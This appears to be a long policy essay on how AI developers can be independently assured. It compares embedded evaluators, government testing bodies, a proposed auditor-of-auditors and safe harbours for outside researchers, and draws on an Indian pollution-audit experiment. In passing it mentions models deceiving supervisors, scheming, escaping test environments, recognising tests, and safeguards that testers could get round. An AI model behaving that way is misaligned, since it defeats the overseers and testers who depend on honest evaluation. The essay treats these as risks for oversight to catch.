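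The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. If Transluce discovers that an unreleased model deceives its supervisors, the board committee will learn of it but the bank won't. Apollo Research considers these models the most important to examine early. OpenAI has legitimate reasons for keeping unreleased products secret, but it could still have let Transluce publish a general conclusion without naming the model or describing how it works.

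Delaying publication can be reasonable when a tester has found a way past a safeguard, because publishing it immediately would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix findings before publication. The bank would want to know how long a developer can wait. If the model goes on sale during the delay, customers may sign contracts without knowing about a fault that the developer and tester know about.

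Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger, since Anthropic gave up any veto and said it would require only narrow redactions. Boero (2026) wrote in the title of a French news report, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biological risk specialist SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

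Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a company can withhold even without a veto. METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a plausible concern given the subject.

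METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This matters because readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently, but can't check because it is redacted.

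Accountants also keep most of their evidence private, but readers can rely on their profession's safeguards. METR has to earn readers' trust mainly through its reputation and its candour about what it left out.

### Funding, staff and access

METR takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce, also a nonprofit, is taking no payment for the OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture for evaluation work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

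A tester that declines payment has one less reason to please a developer, but developers also supply other things that testers need. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and says they have provided access and tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing free tokens would affect an organisation that runs thousands of tests.

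The other testers' commercial interests vary. Apollo Research offers a product called Watcher alongside its evaluation work. It has also helped OpenAI stress-test methods for training models not to scheme, and will now assess the alignment of OpenAI's models. This conflict of interest is milder than that of a consultancy testing controls it designed, because Apollo Research may not have designed anything it will examine. But it might find it awkward to report a weakness that its earlier work missed.

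In 2025 Anthropic joined a $50 million funding round for Goodfire. A rival of OpenAI therefore owns part of one of OpenAI's assessors. The ownership condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would bar Goodfire from examining Anthropic but not OpenAI. A bank might still want to know about the investment before comparing Goodfire's findings on OpenAI with another assessor's findings on Anthropic.

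In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding.

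OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI was holding back to check results. Epoch AI's leaders said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. They also said that their contract had prevented them from disclosing the funding earlier, and that they should have negotiated harder for transparency. None of this shows that OpenAI's score was false, but outsiders had spent weeks treating FrontierMath as an independent test without knowing who had paid for it.

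People also move between testers and developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI, and Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, came from Google DeepMind. This is hard to avoid when few people have the necessary skill and developers employ many of them. OpenAI's programme includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which can reduce the threat to independence if the periods are long enough.

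In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from examining Anthropic. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

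METR's publications suggest that it is willing to embarrass the companies that host it. It has drawn attention to the 16-person survey, the missing evidence in its November report and gaps in both companies' monitoring. This is a sign of independence of mind. Gyges's criticism is mostly about independence in appearance, and is strong on that point.

The point about authority is harder to answer. METR's list of evaluations includes four reports on OpenAI models between April 2025 and June 2026, all produced in partnership with the company. If OpenAI stopped cooperating after an unwelcome report, METR might have little to say about the next unreleased model. METR was able to evaluate the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement because the developers had released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone could run them. Testers can't do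 this with unreleased Claude or GPT models.

### The field's own rules and the EU code

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside assessments, covering the evaluator's independence, access and transparency. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Readers could then compare the pilot with other assessments that use the standard, and see whether a developer chose the staff or limited what the tester could say.

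AEF-1 has no licensing board behind it, so a tester that violates it mainly risks reputational damage. AEF-1 also deals more with the conditions of an assessment than with the assessment's quality, so a tester could be fully independent, disclose everything and still write poor tests.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the code among the rules it is designed to meet. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test models that might pose systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, in addition to testing the models themselves.

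The code requires these evaluators to have expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill and experience in testing models. They must protect the information they receive and have suitable security. They must also be financially and operationally independent of the developer and free to reach their own conclusions. The developer must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the questions and answers from their tests without permission. Otherwise, it could learn what the testers ask and train its next model to do well on those questions.

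A developer does not have to use external evaluators if it can show that its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it has searched properly, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The second exception is understandable in a field with so few testers, but it relies heavily on the developer to search properly. The developer also decides who counts as qualified. This is much looser than the system for notified bodies, whose competence a national authority has to assess first. A developer could choose an inexperienced tester and argue that this met the terms, although the EU's AI Office could object.

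Some testers want their field to be run more like a profession. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. It also proposes standard terms of engagement, so that a company could not shop around for a favourable auditor. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have to follow these rules and would probably also gain business from them.

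### No licence and no standard opinion

Anyone can currently open a testing company without a licence and call its reports independent evaluations. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have strong reputations among AI researchers, but a bank's purchasing department may not know that and has no register of testers to check.

Testers also have no common form of opinion. METR's recent publications include a measurement with heavy caveats, reviews of companies' risk reports, a list of weaknesses in a monitoring system and an account of an incident. Each form suited its purpose. But when a tester writes that it agrees with a developer that a risk is very low, the bank can't tell from that statement alone whether this is closer to reasonable or limited assurance. It would have to work that out from the whole report, including any appendix on process. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance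 levels to deal with this.

Technical testers don't issue a standard opinion, partly by choice. METR once clarified that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything. A tester can be useful without reaching a formal conclusion, since a measured refusal rate or a newly found vulnerability is valuable in itself. Under the White House accord, however, someone has to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, and a set of interesting findings would not establish that.

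Most testers have also paid little attention to governance. Testing a model can't show whether the board received the safety team's warnings, whether a manager overruled them before a launch, or whether staff followed the internet-approval rule from January to June. Brundage and colleagues warn that even rigorous model evaluations are insufficient for this reason. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes decisions about safety.

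Working inside the companies gives testers a chance to do more of this. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work, and asked whether agents would have the opportunity to cause harm as well as the means. This goes well beyond testing a finished model through an outside connection. Still, six people at Anthropic can't examine everything, and most of them presumably weren't trained to review board minutes or sample approvals over half a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations that lack some of the necessary skills should subcontract or form consortia. Testing organisations and accountancy firms could therefore hire each other's specialists.

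Published research on AI audits has the same gap. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) reviewed audits that look at how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings. Starting from 4,259 documents, the review found 58 that fitted and compared them with aircraft audits, in which an independent outsider follows an established standard and tests the whole system when the risk comes from the whole system.

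Davis and colleagues had selected the 58 documents for meeting the last of these conditions, but most failed the other two. Most lacked an independent external auditor, and nearly three-quarters used an internal approach. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents used more than 28 approaches to assess 33 qualities, from accuracy to trust. Davis and colleagues concluded that these audits "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits".

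The study found that even some of the supposed system audits measured only the model. One claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but reported measures such as sensitivity, the share of real cancers the model catches. A hospital would also need to know whether images reach the model in the right format and whether doctors act sensibly on its answers. Only 6.9% of the documents included an assessment of oversight, meaning who has the authority to make decisions and whether they use it.

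The review is better evidence about academic work than about the testers now inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Davis and colleagues searched the databases in November 2024, mostly found academic papers, and could have missed work that companies never published. About two-thirds of the documents proposed or conceptualised an audit rather than applying an existing method. Limited access may also help explain the lack of outside auditors, since in many cases only insiders could get at the data and the model. Embedded testers have begun to solve the access problem, but they still have no established standard to audit against.

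## The case for public examiners and a public supervisor of auditors

Anthropic could end METR's access to its models, and OpenAI decides which of its models Transluce may see. Neither these testers nor accountancy firms and certifiers can make an unwilling developer hand over a document. A legislature could give someone that power and could also decide who may call themselves an AI auditor.

People who want government involved in AI assurance disagree about what it should do. Some want government staff to examine AI systems directly. Others would leave the examining to private firms, which a public body would license and inspect. A third proposal would protect researchers who have no contract with the developer and give them access to its systems. A country could adopt all three, but they would cost different amounts and help different people.

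### Government testing in Britain and the United States

Britain has gone furthest with direct testing. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. It also has priority use of publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. Its first public report on trends, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests in areas such as cyber, chemistry and biology. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the institute found that safeguards were getting better, but that someone could still get round them in every system it tested. Protection also varied between companies, and a firm that works for one developer can't make that comparison.

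The American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small centre in the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 NIST, the federal standards institute that houses it, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

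These agreements are voluntary. NIST also describes the centre as the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and joint research. A body with that job needs developers' goodwill, which it could lose if it has to tell the public that a model is unsafe.

The bank from the earlier examples would get little direct use from most of this work. A government test may make the model safer, but it doesn't give the bank assurance if only the developer and a few officials see the results.

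Government testers have some knowledge that private testers lack. If a model gives instructions for a nuclear or chemical weapon, experts may need classified information to judge whether the instructions would work. A private tester might have to rely on published science and guess at the rest.

### Government assessment of a few large developers

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology makes the most direct argument for a government assessor. Khan reviews OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal AI law provision by provision. OpenAI wants large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and the federal centre to certify private assessors and evaluate the most capable models before release.

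Khan questions whether private assessors are needed. The US government uses them to check cloud services because there are too many services for officials to assess. That reason is weak for frontier AI, which has roughly five developers. A government assessor could start sooner, since nobody would first have to build a system for certifying private firms. It would not depend on fees from the companies it examined and would be closer to the classified data.

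But the examiners would have more work than the number of developers suggests. If each of the five releases six models a year, and each evaluation takes five people six weeks, the evaluations would take 900 person-weeks a year, or about 20 full-time staff. If the examiners also tested three internal versions for every model released, they would need about 80. The British institute could probably manage that if it did little else. Khan accepts that the workload could grow as versions and internal uses multiply, and thinks a mix of public and private assessors is reasonable.

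The argument also applies only to frontier developers and the most severe risks. OpenAI's blueprint covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development, but not discrimination or fraud. Nobody working under it would look at SmartLoan's identity check, which rejects 9% of genuine dark-skinned applicants. Many thousands of companies use AI to make decisions about people, and no government could examine all of them with its own staff.

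Supporters of government examination also disagree about what should happen after a bad result. Under OpenAI's plan, the federal centre could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that this would make the requirement weakest when the examiners had the most work, and suggests matching the centre's funding to its workload or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. Anthropic's rival plan, published eight days after OpenAI's and modelled on aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

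A power to block goes beyond assurance because the examiner reports its findings and also decides what the developer may do. That power is most valuable for preventing disasters that a lawsuit or a published report can't undo. The bank would still have questions, since a model could be safe enough to release but unsuitable for assessing loans.

### Limited expertise and political pressure

The American centre shows how badly a public examiner can fare. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April its director was hired and fired within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in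 August Congress began asking why.

More money would help, and a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implies about $100 million a year for the centre. Khan thinks the main costs at that level would be scarce experts and secure computing facilities, because running a model for a test costs much less than training one. But the AI Security Institute warned in July that lower-budget tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agency that stopped its tests early to save money could therefore get a reassuring result for a dangerous model.

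Money alone won't solve a government's shortage of experts, because many of the people who know how to evaluate frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and some will want to go back. OpenAI proposes faster hiring and temporary "tours of duty" in government. Khan notes that faster hiring would not close the pay gap, and that the plan lacks rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods. METR and Apollo Research face the same problem, so it is not a reason to prefer private testers. Britain's institute shows that a government can recruit a sizeable technical staff if it is willing to pay for one.

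Political pressure is harder to deal with. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. In October, Bueno Rebolledo (2026) had cited a report by The Information that some of the centre's officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither report shows that anyone has changed a finding, but the arrangement makes the centre look less independent. The government also buys from AI companies, which gives it another reason to prefer good news about their models.

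Secrecy makes this harder to judge from outside. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that in August the White House declined to release the framework for evaluating models that it had reviewed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In September, a group of advocacy organisations asked President Trump to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep test questions about weapons secret, but much weaker ones to hide the general criteria. Accountants would not accept an assurance engagement whose intended users couldn't see the criteria.

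Legislators can reduce these risks. They could give the agency's head a fixed term, fund the agency for several years at a time and require it to publish its results unless it can justify withholding them. Khan would also have the agency publish its methods, get independent experts to validate them and keep the final say over their wording, even where developers contribute. American car safety offers a precedent. The Associated Press notes that government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data, so buyers don't have to take the manufacturer's word. These safeguards would make it harder for a government to interfere quietly, though they wouldn't stop a determined one.

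### What two assessment firms want added to the accord

The accord offers none of this for private auditors, as people in the business have complained. It doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews.

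Patrick Sullivan, A-LIGN's vice president of innovation and strategy, made a similar complaint in Federal News Network. Both firms sell this kind of work. A-LIGN's profile page, *Patrick Sullivan*, lists SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 among the firm's services. Sullivan also leads the working group that produced a "body of knowledge" for AI auditors, according to A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025). If a regulator based its exams on that work, A-LIGN would have an advantage. Still, anyone can confirm from the accord's text that the definitions are missing, so the firms' interests matter more when deciding how strict the rules should be and who should write them.

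### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. It is a private body, so it can pay more than the civil service, but it works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

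| Feature | PCAOB | Proposed body for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | The board writes them and the SEC approves them | The body writes them and government gives final approval |
| Board | The SEC appoints five members, exactly two of whom must be or have been CPAs | Significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries; several governments could appoint and remove members |
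| Money | Fees from listed companies and from brokers and dealers | Several different sources |
| Inspections | Every year for firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, at least every three years for most others | Checks on compliance, possibly including repeat audits |
| Penalties | Fines, and bans on firms and individuals | Loss of accreditation, fines or referral for enforcement |

In the plan's repeat audits, a second auditor would redo the first auditor's work with the same access. Suppose an audit firm checks a developer's rule requiring approval for internet access and reports that the developer followed it from January to June. The second team then finds a group of test machines that the first team never asked about, several of which had connected without approval. The supervisor could then question the first firm's work. Without the repeat audit, the error might go unnoticed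 until something went badly wrong at the developer.

Repeating audits would be expensive, and developers would dislike letting in a second team. But the supervisor would need to repeat only a small share of audits to give every firm a reason to be careful. It could also measure how often competent auditors disagree when they see the same evidence. If they disagree often, customers should not put much trust in any single opinion.

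The supervisor could remove a bad firm from the market, filling a gap that private testers have left. It could also set stricter independence rules for accountancy firms than Part 4B of their code does. But it would not by itself change who chooses and pays the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues expect such a body to take time to set up because it needs new laws. Until then, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent checks on audits, with public reports at least every quarter. These reports would cover how many audits the existing firms could carry out and whether published audits contain enough detail for others to repeat them. Bad publicity can put pressure on an audit firm, but no one can revoke its licence, because AI auditors don't need one.

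The plan's supporters have interests of their own. Miles Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported in January that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and that its funders included Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company. People from both organisations also contributed to the proposal, and the AI Underwriting Company is behind the AIUC-1 certificate. Giving outsiders significant representation on the new body's board, as suggested, would therefore be a sensible precaution against influence from the proposal's backers as well as from developers.

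*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) makes a narrower proposal. It argues that a growing number of audit standards can do harm, because the standards conflict with one another and fall out of date. It calls for a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods as AI changes. Such a board could exist without the power to inspect audit firms, but it would then rely on auditors to follow its standards voluntarily. The PCAOB both sets standards for auditors and inspects audit firms.

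The accounting precedent is only partly encouraging. More than 20 years after the PCAOB's creation, inspectors still find serious faults in financial audits, so supervision has made the faults visible but has not made the work reliably good. The PCAOB is also vulnerable to politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have moved its work into the SEC, although the Senate dropped that part.

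### State laws and the British plan

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's later law, SB 53, is already in force and doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. Large developers must instead publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks.

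Another California bill, SB 813, would have rewarded developers for getting certified instead of requiring it. As introduced in 2025, it let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and gave certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, so the scheme's rigour would have depended heavily on how closely the attorney general supervised those bodies.

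OpenAI wants Congress to build on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, then stop states from regulating the same risks. In its blueprint, it also proposes that audits cover a developer's safety framework, internal controls and governance. Khan objects that the audit would check whether a developer followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete. Khan also warns that Congress might override the state laws before there were any certified assessors to do the federal work, which could leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now.

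Britain has tried to build up the profession without licensing it. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*. The department planned to bring together professional bodies, assurance firms and others to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills AI assurance requires. This group would also work out what information assurance providers need from the companies they examine. Professional certification or registration would come later. The department set aside £11 million for new assurance methods and planned to invite the first applications in spring 2026.

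The British plan starts with the right questions, because nobody can license auditors sensibly before deciding what they should know. But a careless firm can ignore a voluntary code, and the plan has no way to make developers share the information that assurance providers need. The government seems to give higher priority to testing models itself, since the AI Security Institute's budget for one year is six times the whole fund.

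### Slow rules and small firms

Public rules take years to write, while AI models change in months. In 2025, for example, the PCAOB delayed its new quality control standard for audit firms by a year, to 15 December 2026, according to a newsletter from The IIA, a professional body for internal auditors. Khan points to a 2022 law that required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents count.

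Brundage and colleagues would keep audit goals general and lasting but let the methods change. For instance, a law could require auditors to test whether a model can get out of its test environment, without specifying the tests. The supervisor could then replace a test once models had learned to recognise it.

The supervisor's freedom has limits. Khan points out that before changing a binding rule, American agencies normally have to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons. This is slow, but it lets outsiders see who is asking for the change and lets companies plan ahead. It is probably best to put independence, access and publication into rules that are hard to change, and test methods into guidance that the supervisor can revise quickly.

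Small developers object instead to the cost. A $2 million audit takes 0.02% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $20 million. Khan compares the requirement to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it begins to compete with the leaders. Desai also warns that assurance could become too expensive for small firms, and wants requirements to match the risk. A threshold based on what a model can do would exempt most start-ups but still, rightly, cover a small company with a very dangerous model.

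Licensing could also shut out small audit firms. The Big Four can afford exams, inspections and insurance, but a 15-person laboratory that excels at testing for biological risks may not be able to. NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, found in *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) that the supply of capable evaluators already lagged behind the pace of AI, although it also cited research in favour of accreditation. Brundage and colleagues would let unaccredited specialists do limited jobs, such as technical analysis, within an accredited team. They also suggest training academics, who have many of the necessary skills and could use the income.

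Small auditors may also fear lawsuits. A developer whose share price fell after a bad report could sue an auditor whose fee was a tiny fraction of the sum at stake. Brundage and colleagues therefore want limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They still want the developer, the auditor or both to be liable when something within the audit's scope causes harm.

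### Researchers without a contract

Licensed auditors would still mostly examine what someone had asked them to examine. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Deborah Raji and three co-authors argued that some of the most important discoveries about harmful AI had come from academics, journalists, campaigners and others who were neither employed nor contracted by the company involved. Their findings had led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and the withdrawal or redesign of systems.

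Public examiners can miss a problem simply because nobody has told them to measure it. Face recognition is the best example. NIST, a government laboratory, had tested commercial systems regularly for years, but it did not measure differences between demographic groups until after outside researchers published *Gender Shades*, a study of how such systems performed for people of different sexes and skin colours. NIST then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. It had the skill and access to find this earlier.

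The same thing could happen with SmartLoan. Its reports give only the overall rejection rate of 1.8%, so neither its managers nor its certifier has noticed a problem. A university researcher could test the tool without seeing any of SmartLoan's code, by recruiting 200 dark-skinned and 200 light-skinned volunteers and asking each to verify their identity. At the rates in the earlier example, the tool would reject about 18 of the first group and two of the second.

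However, SmartLoan might treat the volunteers as fake applicants, close their accounts and threaten to sue. Developers' terms of use can also forbid the tests that a safety researcher needs to run. A researcher who asks a model for help with a cyberattack, to see whether it refuses, looks much like a criminal and may lose access.

Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for this work, meaning promises or laws that would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. To qualify, researchers would have to test in good faith under published rules, report dangerous findings responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive data. Developers could promise this protection now, as many software companies already do for people who report security flaws, but only a law could bind unwilling developers.

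Protection from lawsuits does not give anyone access to data. *Outsider Oversight* criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, for offering special access only to academic researchers, which excludes many journalists and campaigners. Access still needs limits, because a developer can't give its confidential records to everyone who claims to be a researcher. A public body could vet applicants, so that the company under examination doesn't choose who examines it.

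*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey that Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini first presented in June 2022, extends the argument to the people AI systems affect. It recommends telling people when an algorithm makes a decision about them, giving those most likely to be harmed a role in audits, and publishing the main findings so that others can review them. Unless rejected SmartLoan applicants are told that an algorithm was involved, they may not know to complain about it.

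Unlike auditors, uncontracted researchers usually can't test a model before its release, read board minutes or check whether engineers followed the internet-approval rule for six months. They also choose their own subjects, so a lack of published research on a company may only mean that no researcher has looked at it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that people don't conventionally call such work an audit. Public examiners could still use it to decide where to look. *Outsider Oversight* found that agencies with limited staff often start inspections after a complaint or a sign of high risk. A test with 400 volunteers would give a regulator good reason to inspect SmartLoan's files.

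## Whether auditors can be independent of the companies that pay them

A developer that hires an auditor under the White House accord will normally choose the firm, negotiate the fee and decide whether to hire it again. This gives the auditor a reason to please the developer, and the dispute is over whether anything stops the auditor from acting on it.

Accountants' professional bodies and others argue that ethics codes, licences, liability and reputation keep auditors independent enough, because an auditor who skews a report for one client risks losing many others. Opponents argue that auditors tend to favour whoever chooses and pays them, whatever their code says, and often don't notice.

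The argument that reputation keeps auditors honest depends on the odds of getting caught. Suppose a firm earns $5 million from a developer and would lose $100 million in damages and other business if a false report came to light. If the firm thought only about money, it would sign a false report whenever the chance of discovery was below 5%. Most partners think about more than money, but the restraint is weakest where discovery is least likely. False accounts tend to come out when a company runs out of cash, whereas a weak safeguard on an AI model may go unnoticed for years because nobody has exploited it.

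The opposing argument applies even if auditors are honest. Suppose an auditor finds four late approvals in a sample of 200 and has to decide whether they amount to a failure. Either answer might be reasonable. If auditors choose the answer that favours the client slightly more often when the client can replace them, the bias will show up over hundreds of audits but not in any single file.

An experiment could settle whether auditors can be independent of the companies that pay them by having the same auditors examine similar companies under different arrangements, and having someone else check the facts afterwards. Four economists ran almost exactly this experiment in India.

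### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in the state of Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules were otherwise strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

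In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a trial of a different system, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| Part of the system | Ordinary plants | Plants under the new rules |
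|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Fee | The plant negotiated it and paid 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat checks |

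Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to take second readings at a sample of ordinary plants, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare these readings with the auditors' figures under both systems.

The ordinary system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while repeat checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to pick one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

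Under the new rules, false readings of this kind fell by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more breaches at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms signing up. This result matters most for the wider argument because the auditors' training, licences and reputations were the same in both settings. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors still placed 39% of their smoke readings just under the limit, while the repeat checks found only 14% there.

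The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary), or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL. A few very dirty plants account for much of this average fall. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

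Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when emissions were over ten times the limit.

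### Four changes in one package

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes improved accuracy most, because each plant got all of them or none. *Outsider Oversight* cites it as evidence that audits were more accurate when a common pool paid for them. They were, but those plants had also lost their choice of auditor, the fee had almost doubled and someone was checking the readings.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the audit reform depend on one another. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can look for a lenient one. Without repeat checks, an auditor can keep a higher fee without doing more work. Repeat checks are less effective if a reputation for leniency still attracts clients, and random assignment helps little if the fee is too low to cover the work.

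The accuracy bonus started only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonus began in January. The timing suggests that paying for accuracy made auditors more honest. But nobody randomised the bonus, so something else that changed that month could have contributed.

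The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man, arguing that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors the plant chooses and pays. The criticism is partly right, because improving on a market full of invented readings doesn't show that a well-supervised accountancy firm is biased. But the old system had qualifications, recertification, rotation and penalties, which are the usual safeguards when clients pay their auditors. In practice, hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, and those rules achieved little.

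Gujarat later adopted much of the reform. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, the regulator's leaders approved changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random and that plants pay a fixed cost. Plants therefore still pay, but they can no longer choose their auditor or bargain over the price. J-PAL gives no separate figures on how honestly auditors have reported since.

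### Factories, credit ratings and company accounts

Who pays also seems to affect more professional auditors, though much less. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009, checking for problems such as child labour and blocked fire exits. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buying brand did, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. They recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

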